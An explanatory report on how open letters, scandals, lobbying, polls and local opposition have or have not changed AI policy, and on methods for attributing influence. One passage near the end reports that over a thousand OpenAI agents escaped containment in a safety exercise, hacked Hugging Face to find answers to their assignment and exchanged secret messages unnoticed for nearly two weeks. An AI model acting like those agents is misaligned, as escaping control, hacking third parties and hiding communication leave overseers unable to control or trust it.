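# Which Routes to Influence Have Changed AI Policy So Far

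## What a theory of change is, and how to tell whether one has worked

AI policy is the set of rules for how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Some are laws, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and a growing number of US state statutes. Others are technical standards, clauses in union contracts, court orders, or companies' public promises. Legislators, judges and company executives decide most of these rules, while academics, campaigners, trade unions, parents, novelists and the companies that will have to follow the rules try to influence those decisions.

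A theory of change is an explicit account, in steps that other people can check, of how someone expects an action to lead to a desired result. Charities and their funders made the term common because they needed to explain why a programme ought to work, and people in AI governance have taken it up. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, has one part on the actors who could shape advanced AI, the levers each of them holds, and the "pathways to influence" by which other people might affect how those actors use them.

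Suppose, for example, that some parents want a pedestrian crossing outside a school and decide to start a petition. Their theory of change has four premises.

1. If 400 residents sign, the town council will put the crossing on its agenda.
2. With the petition in front of them, a majority of councillors will vote for a crossing that they would otherwise have turned down.
3. The council will then pay for the crossing and build it.
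4. Once the crossing exists, drivers will stop at it and fewer children will get hurt.

Any of these premises could be false while the others are true. The one about the councillors' votes is the easiest to get wrong, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the council's road engineers had already put the crossing into next year's budget, the parents would still see the agenda item, the vote, the building work and the safer road, even though their petition had changed nothing. Arguments about who influenced AI policy are very often about a premise of this kind.

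### Five routes

Most organised attempts to shape AI rules follow one of five routes, and each has its own doubtful step.

Public discourse covers open letters, press campaigns, advertising and research written for a wide audience. People who take this route expect attention to change what voters and officials regard as urgent, and officials to write a rule in response. Attention often rises and falls without leading to a rule.

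An insider role is a position that gives direct access to the people drafting a rule, such as expert adviser, appointed drafter, bill sponsor or lobbyist. In this short chain, the insider suggests wording and the drafter uses it. It is hard to know whether the drafter would have written much the same thing without the suggestion.

Litigation puts the decision before a court. The plaintiff hopes to win an order or damages, and usually also hopes that other companies will change their conduct for fear of being sued. Winning the case does not guarantee that they will.

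Standards bodies are committees, with many members from industry, that write technical specifications. People join them expecting regulators or buyers to treat the finished text as the measure of good practice. In the EU, that expectation has a legal basis. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support EU laws. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that companies following it comply with the law, which is called a presumption of conformity.

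Labour organising means bargaining over how AI is used at work, and striking if the bargaining fails, as Hollywood's writers and actors did in 2023. The doubtful step is getting from a contract to a rule that covers everyone else.

The routes classify people by what they do, whichever side they are on. A company lobbyist who wants to kill a bill and a safety researcher who wants to strengthen it both hold insider roles. Political scientists have also used other categories. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, listed four channels: lobbying officials directly, campaigning to move public opinion, helping to select the decision-makers, and structural power. Structural power requires no activity, since officials may soften a rule because they fear that a firm will invest elsewhere, even if the firm never contacts them. Nobody can choose it as a route, but it is an alternative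 explanation whenever a rule turns out well for business.

### What counts as an outcome

A policy outcome is a change to a binding or publicly declared rule, or the blocking of such a change. Headlines, meetings with ministers and draft proposals are not policy outcomes.

Outcomes also differ in how far they have got. A rule may have been proposed, adopted, brought into force or enforced, and at the last stage it has changed conduct. In the school crossing example, a councillor proposes the crossing, the council votes for it, it opens and drivers become legally bound to stop, the police fine someone who did not, and drivers in general start stopping. A case belongs at the furthest stage it has reached. Many apparent victories achieve less than they seemed to because they stall between stages. Legislators can adopt a law that takes effect in two years and then postpone the date, or an agency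 can have a law in force and never bring a case under it.

The stages don't always happen in order. Companies sometimes change their conduct before a law takes effect, to prepare for it. A voluntary commitment, which is a company's public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own, can be adopted and can change conduct, but a regulator can act on a broken promise only if another law covers it, such as a ban on deceiving consumers. Changed conduct is also the hardest stage to confirm, because a company may publish a rule that only describes what it already did.

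Blocking a rule counts as an outcome because it is some people's goal. If only new rules counted, successful opponents of regulation would appear to have had no influence. Dür gives the example of an oil industry forum that opposed a proposed European fund to compensate victims of oil pollution. The fund was never created, and the forum also got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. The researcher who studied the case still judged the forum not particularly influential, because its influence touched only technical questions. Dür disagreed, since the forum had got what it asked for. Similarly, a group that wanted no rule and ends up with a mild one may have prevented a severe one. Dür calls the general problem counteractive lobbying, where each side's effort hides the effect of the other's.

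A blocked rule counts as an outcome only if someone had put forward a definite proposal with a real chance of adoption, such as a bill that both chambers of a legislature had passed. Otherwise, every rule that nobody wrote would count as a success for someone.

### How the rules get made

In the EU, the European Commission, the Union's executive, drafts and publishes a proposed law. The Council, made up of national ministers, and the European Parliament, made up of members elected by citizens (MEPs), then each decide which amendments they want. Negotiators from both meet the Commission in closed three-way talks, known as trilogues, to agree on one text. Both institutions must approve the result, the Parliament by a simple majority and the Council usually by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the population. To amend or delay a law it has already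 adopted, the EU must normally repeat the whole procedure.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle what their users post, took about two years to go from public consultation to final passage. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) reconstructs the process. The Commission opened a three-month public consultation in June 2020, which drew 2,863 responses, and published its draft that December. The Council reached its position in November 2021, the negotiators struck a deal in April 2022, and the Parliament passed the final text that summer. The law took full effect in early 2024. Anyone who claims to have shaped such a law has to say when, during those two years of consultation, drafting and amendment, they did so.

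US states move faster. A legislator sponsors and introduces a bill, and both chambers must pass the same text (Nebraska has only one chamber). The governor can then sign or veto the bill, and in most states it becomes law without a signature if the governor does neither. Legislators can override a veto, generally with a two-thirds vote, but they seldom do. The governor can therefore stop a bill that both chambers passed, which is why lobbying so often peaks in the weeks when the governor is deciding.

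Congress can also pass a statute that cancels state laws on a subject, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. This is called pre-emption, and Congress can do it without replacing the state laws with a strong federal rule. A company that dislikes the laws of several states may find it easier to lobby for one federal statute than to fight in each state capital.

Federal agencies make rules too. They publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and must consider those comments before issuing the final version.

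A collective agreement is a contract between a union and the employers who sign it, and it binds only those parties. A film studio that has signed a clause on AI must honour it, but a technology company that never signed owes performers nothing under that clause. Legislators could bind that company too by writing similar terms into a statute.

### How to show that someone caused an outcome

Attribution is the judgement that a route caused an outcome, or part of it, and did not merely precede it. It always requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the people involved had not acted, which nobody can observe. Researchers have several ways to estimate this, but none is good enough alone.

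Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by checking whether each step it implies left evidence. For the school crossing, an investigator would look for the petition in the council's minutes, ask which councillors changed their minds, and check the date on the engineers' budget. The clerk would have recorded the petition whether or not it swayed anyone, so finding it in the minutes would prove little, although its absence would disprove the parents' claim. If a councillor had emailed a colleague before the vote to say the signatures had changed her mind, that would be hard to explain unless the petition had influenced her. A budget line for the crossing dated before the petition would nearly disprove the parents' claim.

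Scholars of lobbying use this method more than any other. Dür cites Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large companies, and its part in the Single European Act, the 1980s treaty that set the EU on course for its single market. As evidence, Cowles used the club's access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2025) takes a similar approach, following the AI Act through the legislative process to find where protection of fundamental rights rose or fell.

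Dür made clear that the method tends to underestimate influence. Much lobbying happens in private, so the record may omit a link in the chain that did exist, and a strict investigator will then conclude that there was no influence. Researchers interview the people who were there to fill such gaps, but those people misremember and have reasons to slant their accounts.

A second kind of evidence comes from comparing an actor's requests with the final text. If a group asked in March for an unusual definition and the June draft contains it word for word, that is much stronger evidence than a general resemblance. Software can now do this matching in bulk. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) gathered 48,970 documents that they classed as position papers, from 2,558 interest groups, and compared them with MEPs' speeches and amendments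 from the 2014 to 2019 parliamentary term. They had no list of true links between lobbyists and politicians to check against, so they used retweets and disclosed meetings as stand-ins. Given one linked pair and one unlinked pair, their best method ranked the linked pair higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caution that a match shows similar views but does not by itself show influence. An MEP may quote a trade association because it persuaded her, or because she already agreed with it and quoting it saved her staff time.

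Comparing similar cases is a more direct way to test what would have happened otherwise. If a neighbouring town with the same kind of road and no petition got its crossing in the same year, the parents' petition may have been unnecessary. American states allow such comparisons because many of them consider similar AI bills at about the same time, some with a strong campaign behind them and some without. But campaigners choose states where they expect to win, so a state where they won may have been ready to act anyway. States also copy one another, so a campaign in one state may lead to a law in a neighbouring state that had no campaign.

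The last measure, preference attainment, is how close a final rule is to what an actor asked for. Because it is a number, researchers can use it to compare hundreds of actors, but it is also the measure that most easily misleads.

A rule's strictness can be scored from 0, no rule, to 100, the strictest anyone proposes. In a hypothetical case, group A wants 40, group B wants 100, and the legislature settles on 40. A group's attainment is 1 − d/100, where d is the distance between the score it wanted and the outcome, so A scores 1 and B scores 1 − 60/100, or 0.4. By this measure, A won outright and B mostly lost. But if the legislature would have settled on 10 without B's campaign and still on 40 without A's, then B's campaign raised the rule's strictness by 30 points and A's had no effect.

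| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| What the group wanted | 40 | 100 |
| Distance from the outcome of 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Preference attainment | 1 | 0.4 |
| Outcome without the group | 40 | 10 |
| How far the group moved the outcome | 0 | 30 |

B moved the rule by 30 points, while A had no effect and just wanted what the legislature was already going to do. A country with an extreme position can move a treaty a long way and still end up far from the outcome it wanted. Dür suspected that something like this explains an odd result in a study of the 1992 climate convention, which ranked actors' influence by how close the final treaty was to their positions. The study ranked the United States substantially below the EU and Japan, and only slightly above the oil-exporting countries.

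One improvement is to measure success from where policy would stand if no new law passed. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, called this the reversion point and defined success as the actor's distance from it minus the actor's distance from the outcome. An actor scores above zero if the law brought policy closer to what it wanted and below zero if the law moved policy further away. In one of their cases, the EU was setting limits on tyre noise. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no tightening, at 0, which was also the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted the tightest limit, at 100, and the outcome was at about 75. The environmental groups therefore score about 100 − 25 = 75 and the manufacturers about 0 − 75 = −75.

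In the invented example, with no rule as the reversion point, the formula gives A a score of 40 − 0 = 40 and B a score of 100 − 60 = 40. The tie is fairer to B than the first measure was, but it still credits A, who did nothing. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall acknowledged that their own measure captures success, which can come from luck. Only the bottom row of the table shows influence, and it requires an estimate of the outcome without the group's involvement, which has to come from process tracing or a comparable case.

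Process tracing tends to understate influence because some links in the causal chain go unrecorded, while preference attainment tends to overstate it because any match between what a group wanted and what happened can be counted as influence. That is the practical argument for using several methods on the same question, as Dür advised, though Dür also warned that nobody has a good rule for what to do when the methods disagree.

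### What researchers have found

The same article on interest group success is one of the larger attempts to count winners. It draws on interviews with Commission officials about 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, divides the proposals into 112 contested issues, and places 1,043 lobbying actors, 651 of them business interests, on the 0-to-100 scales. As a check, coders identified 251 positions from the groups' written submissions, and these closely matched the positions from the interviews.

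Business actors did badly, averaging −1.82 on a score that can run from −100 to +100, while citizen groups averaged 25.16. Measured against the reversion point, 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost, while 39% of business actors gained and 44% lost. Dür and colleagues suggest this is because the Commission mostly proposes new regulation, so by the time a proposal exists, business is defending a status quo that is already set to change. Yet the typical business actor still stood closer to the final law than the typical citizen group did. Simple distance would therefore have made business look like the winner, which is the same confusion as between A and B.

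Business averaged 9.57 on issues with little conflict between interest groups and −8.65 on issues with a lot. It averaged −2.64 where the Parliament was a full co-legislator and 23.59 where the Parliament only gave an opinion, and in the latter setting it outscored the citizen groups. If that pattern carries over to AI, companies should do best in places with few outsiders and little publicity, and standards committees are an obvious candidate.

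This evidence has one large gap, which the researchers pointed out themselves. They studied only proposals that the Commission had published, so their data miss cases where a company persuaded officials never to propose a rule. Their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, by Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, added three case studies and came to a slightly different conclusion, that business is no more influential than other interests. American evidence points in roughly the same direction. Dür reported that a project following 98 issues in Washington found that money was a weak predictor of success and that business did only slightly better than everyone else.

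Studies of AI and technology policy have mostly measured activity and access, which come earlier in the chain than policy outcomes. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, is one such count, based on five years of lobbying disclosures. According to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), one in four lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025, more than worked on defence or energy. That figure uses Public Citizen's definition of AI issues, which includes data centres and self-driving vehicles, so it is broader than it sounds. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings MEPs held about the AI Act in 2023 and 86% of those senior Commission officials held. These counts measure companies' activity and access, not whether they got the policies they wanted. In the earlier EU data, business actors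 also outnumbered everyone else, but they lost more often than they won.

Much of the AI literature uses the term "regulatory capture" loosely. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence brought about. This definition excludes weak rules that legislators would have written anyway and successful lobbying for good rules. They interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about how AI companies exert influence in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials talk about and how, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine the control of information, seven officials' deference to high-status people, and seven influence over the media. The experts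 worried most that capture would lead to weak regulation or none.

Dür calls this kind of evidence "attributed influence". Researchers collect it by asking informed people who has power. It covers every channel at once, including those that leave no documents, but it also measures reputation. Experts who have read that big companies are powerful will repeat this to an interviewer, and none of the 17 interviewees came from industry. The interviews are useful for deciding where to look, but they cannot show whether any given AI rule would have been different without the influence they describe.

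Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles published around the AI Act negotiations and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common involved shaping the story, above all by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and the next most common involved breaking existing laws or stretching their meaning. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. Each instance is a reported tactic that may not have succeeded.

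The written comments that US agencies invite give a more direct view of what officials receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 federal requests for comment related to AI. It started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and other unusable files. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law. This counts against the theory that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical material, and the paper concluded that there was little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture. The study did not measure how agencies weigh the comments, so they may still give more weight to a thin letter from a large company than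 to a well-sourced one from a university.

Research on whether public comments change agency rules is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Large computational studies have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what the rule contains. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in roughly two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love thinks agencies cite comments to protect themselves in court. Being named in a rule's preamble is therefore rather weak evidence that an organisation influenced the rule.

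Gorwa and colleagues came closest to following lobbying on a single technology law from the inside. They used freedom of information requests, the EU's lobbying register and the work of watchdog groups to trace how platform companies lobbied on the Digital Services Act. Google disclosed 33 meetings with the Commission in 2020. Meta had the equivalent of 17 full-time lobbyists and an €8 million lobbying budget in the EU in 2022, and Amazon spent more than €8 million on a campaign in German newspapers in 2021. Large firms also financed groups that spoke in the name of small businesses. Gorwa and colleagues declined to say what difference the lobbying made, because too many actors were pushing at once and the decisive talks took place in private. They thought it might prove impossible to isolate the effect.

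### Why claims of influence run high

People who seek influence have reasons to misreport it. A campaign group needs its donors to believe that their money worked, and a trade association must justify its fees. Officials, by contrast, want to appear independent, so the two sides of a meeting can give contradictory accounts. Dür noted that lobbyists sometimes play down their influence to avoid provoking an opposing lobby, and that in European trade policy business and non-governmental organisations each complained of the other's power. A claim about influence is most useful when it goes against the interest of the person making it, as when an official concedes that an outsider supplied the wording.

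Memory and record-keeping add a second distortion. People remember the open letter that preceded a law and forget the dozens that no law followed. Researchers also tend to study dramatic cases. Gorwa and colleagues noticed the same habit among watchdogs, who publish reports when companies seem to have got their way and rarely when officials turned them down. Judging how well a route works requires counting the failures too, since ten successes in twelve attempts is a much better record than ten in five hundred.

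The hardest problem is that routes act together. On the same scale from 0 to 100, suppose A and B both campaign for a rule at 40, and that with neither campaign the legislature would have stopped at 10. If either campaign would have been enough, the rule stays at 40 when only one is removed, so neither group made a difference individually, although together they moved the rule by 30 points. If the legislature needed both campaigns to go beyond 10, removing either one returns the rule to 10. Each group can then truthfully claim 30 points, and the two claims add up to 60 for a rule that moved by 30.

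Many cases in AI policy are like the second one. A scandal gets a subject onto the agenda, an adviser has a draft ready, and a pending lawsuit makes companies willing to accept a rule in exchange for certainty. Each could correctly be named as the cause of the law, so it is more useful to ask which step each one supplied. The scandal may explain why legislators acted that year, and the adviser may explain why the bill defines a dangerous model as it does.

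## Public discourse: open letters, scandals and opinion

People who write open letters, expose scandals or run publicity campaigns about AI rely on a causal claim with four premises.

1. Attention from the press and the public makes officials rank an issue higher than they otherwise would.
2. Officials who rank it higher spend time and political capital on it.
3. Their work ends in an adopted rule.
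4. The rule does roughly what the campaigners asked for.

Since 2023, campaigners have tried to change AI policy through public debate on subjects ranging from human extinction to the electricity bills of people who live near data centres.

### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

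In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this one too, as did his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Officials noticed the letters. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement word for word in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. It is harder to judge how much the letters added, because ChatGPT had already made AI front-page news, the EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021, and Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of four AI companies at the White House in early May, weeks before the statement appeared.

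The laboratories did not pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Governments responded to the alarm with summits and promises from companies, but none imposed a moratorium.

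The extinction statement can't be judged in the same way, because its signatories asked for no particular rule. That is probably why the heads of rival companies were willing to sign it, but it also means almost any later policy could be mistaken for its result.

A bill did eventually cite the pause letter. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. Its findings open with experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences" and cite the 2023 letter and a later statement against superintelligence. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it.

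### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of her and other girls into nude ones, and the pictures spread on Snapchat. Her mother spent months trying to get the company to remove them. Nearly nine months after the pictures first appeared, the company took them down after the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, intervened. In June 2024 Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Berry and her mother testified at a Senate field hearing in Texas that month.

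The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. It also requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, along with any identical copies they know of.

The removal deadline is the better evidence that the family's testimony mattered. Many people wanted to punish the makers of deepfakes, and almost every state already had some criminal rule on the subject, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The family complained specifically that a platform had left the pictures up, and the 48-hour duty addresses that problem. Still, US copyright law had long worked by notice and removal, so a drafter who had never heard of Berry could have copied that approach.

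Congress took up the bill twice, which allows a rough comparison. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2024, but the House of Representatives let it lapse at the end of the session. Cruz reintroduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again in February. In March Melania Trump, the new First Lady, held an event at the Capitol with victims, including Berry. The House passed the bill in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The victims and the Senate's support were the same both times, but on the second attempt the White House took an interest and the House had more time left in the session.

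The girls' stories seem to have been enough to get the bill through the Senate, while the House may have needed an insider's push as well. When the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty, its chairman credited Melania Trump's "dedication". His praise is weak evidence of her influence because he is an official in her husband's administration, and the order of events is better evidence.

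The criminal part took effect at once and the platforms' duties a year later, on 19 May 2026. The FTC opened a website for complaints that day, and its chairman had written to fifteen companies the week before, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline (FTC, 2026). On 20 May the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. The law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. Warning letters are an early step in enforcement, and recipients who comply pay no penalty.

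In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Prosecutors can also seize domains under other criminal laws, so the seizures alone do not prove that the Act has changed anything.

While Congress was considering the bill, digital rights groups objected that a two-day deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful pictures rather than investigate complaints, but Congress kept the deadline. The critics had no wealthy ally, because several large platforms, including Meta, Google and Snap, had endorsed the bill.

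### The European ban on nudification systems

Nudification systems turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude or sexual images. When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, the list of prohibited AI uses in Article 5 did not include these systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to add them in July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

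Many people believe that an uproar over Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced this ban. This belief is easier to test than most claims about influence because there are dated records of nearly every step of the uproar.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments best known for postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It contained no ban on nudification. In late December xAI gave Grok, which is built into the social network X, a new image-editing feature, and users began using it to undress women and children in images. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that they made at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at 3 million over eleven days, as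 Eunews reported. The estimates are far apart even allowing for the different periods they cover, but legislators did not wait for a more exact figure.

MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) describes a letter of 15 January in which 57 MEPs, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban these apps. Even after the scandal broke, the lead MEPs left a ban out of their first draft of the Parliament's position, and other political groups had to consider adding one by amendment, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

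The decisive moves came in March. France and Spain had pressed for a ban in the Council, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package without it. The Council added the ban to its position on 10 March. On 11 March, the Parliament's centre-right and centre-left groups agreed to a ban, and the Commission confirmed in a letter to an MEP that existing law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making such images. The Parliament then adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, according to heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May.

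Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the ban. Greens/EFA's *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU* presents it as the group's own initiative, won against resistance from Conservatives. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* credits France and Spain. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who led on the file for one of the Parliament's two responsible committees, said he was proud that the Parliament had fought for the ban. These accounts are compatible. By mid-March, both the Council and the Parliament wanted the ban, so either might have secured it in the final talks even if the other had been indifferent, in which case neither was indispensable.

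All of them have the scandal in common. The strongest testimony on that point comes from Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original AI Act as an adviser to one of the Parliament's lead members. Andrews, in *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*, quotes her recollection that bans were "almost toxic" to national governments at the time, and that only a massive scandal across several countries could have made them consider going further. She said this in January 2026, when Grok was already in the news, which may have coloured her memory. But the Commission's November proposal supports her account, because it reopened the Act without adding a ban.

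The wording of the ban also fits the Grok explanation. EU legislators forbade providers to sell systems meant for making intimate images without consent, such as dedicated undressing apps. They also forbade general-purpose tools for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose makers have not installed adequate safeguards. Grok is the second kind of tool. Drafters might have added that clause anyway, to stop app makers from claiming an innocent purpose, so the wording doesn't prove the explanation. The proposal was also nicknamed the "Grok amendment", a name The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) uses in reporting that Belgium's digital minister had backed it in talks among member states.

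The EU might well have banned nudification without the Grok scandal, though probably not in July 2026. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the Act's list of prohibitions every year. The Commission missed the first deadline, in August 2025, and its eventual review identified nudification as a possible gap, but by then the negotiators had agreed on the ban. Pressure to match other countries would also have grown, since Britain had brought forward its own criminal offence of creating sexual deepfakes in January 2026 and the United States had the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The scandal broke while the omnibus, a package of amendments, was open, and Euronews (2026) quotes McNamara saying that legislators saw it as an "opportunity" to close the gap. If the scandal had broken a year earlier, the EU would have needed a new proposal from the Commission and the full legislative procedure.

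Campaigners got much of what they wanted, but this is better evidence of agreement than of influence. In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin-based group that studies automated decision-making, asked for a ban that would exempt images of people who do not exist and apply only where a provider had neither installed adequate safeguards nor corrected misuse. The final text does both. But the Greens had described their own amendment in similar terms in March, as a duty on companies to take all necessary measures against misuse, so the safeguards idea was already in the Parliament's text before AlgorithmWatch published its paper.

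Enforcement has barely begun. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that most of the biggest undressing sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes an analysis in which nine of the ten leading sites remained online, while one, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. It is hard to judge a law on its first day, but the companies had known the date since July. Some member states were also unprepared. A week before the ban began, Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, a complaint that 81 MEPs raised in a letter. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta to explain how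 they prevent the spread of such tools.

The scandal may also have drawn attention to the easier target, xAI, a large company with a European business to protect. According to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. xAI had restricted Grok's undressing feature under public and regulatory pressure months before the ban existed, first to paying subscribers and then for everyone in places where such images are illegal. AI Forensics found that users could still get around the limits. This partial change owes more to the outcry and the investigations than to the law that followed.

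### Polls and the bill to ban superintelligence

A large majority of Americans have said for years that they want AI to develop more slowly or under firmer rules. In July 2023 YouGov asked voters, on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Some 72% chose slowing down and 8% speeding up. In spring 2025 Gallup offered a choice between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Of those asked, 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development. That June, Pew Research Center asked how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. Half of the respondents were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

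These results don't measure how much people care. Respondents can choose safety rules over speed without giving anything up, and these questions don't show whether the answer would change a vote. The wording also matters, because Gallup's question set speed against safety, and one that set American speed against Chinese speed might well have produced a narrower gap.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be a good test of whether broad public opinion is enough to move Congress. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently prohibit such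 systems. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models, which is close to what the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted governments to do. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders referred to the attack when he announced his bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the agents' secret messages to one another and criticizes OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to notice. Researchers and engineers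 at leading AI companies publicly endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind.

Cappelletti also gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and noted that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, but that alone is weak evidence against the route, since the bill was little more than two months old and the TAKE IT DOWN Act took eleven months from introduction to signature. The 2023 polls are stronger evidence, because the public has heavily favored slowing down for over three years and Congress has enacted no pause or general safety law in that time. Public wariness may be better at blocking proposals, as when the Senate voted in July 2025 to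 drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

### Local opposition to data centres

Opposition has most visibly succeeded in stopping data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Neighbours object to their demand for electricity and water, their noise, and the cost of new power lines. Fortune (2026) quotes a resident who expects utility customers, not the developer, to pay for those lines.

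According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. The project total combines blocked projects with delayed ones that may still be built, and local opposition may be only one of several causes of the delays. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 may arrive late, and lists power supply and permits among the reasons.

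Individual cases are more convincing. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing community feedback. A company has little to gain from admitting that local opposition changed its plans, though doing so also helps it avoid seeming to ignore residents. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre project after crowded public meetings. The developer went ahead with the site outside the city's control, so opponents won a binding decision but did not stop construction.

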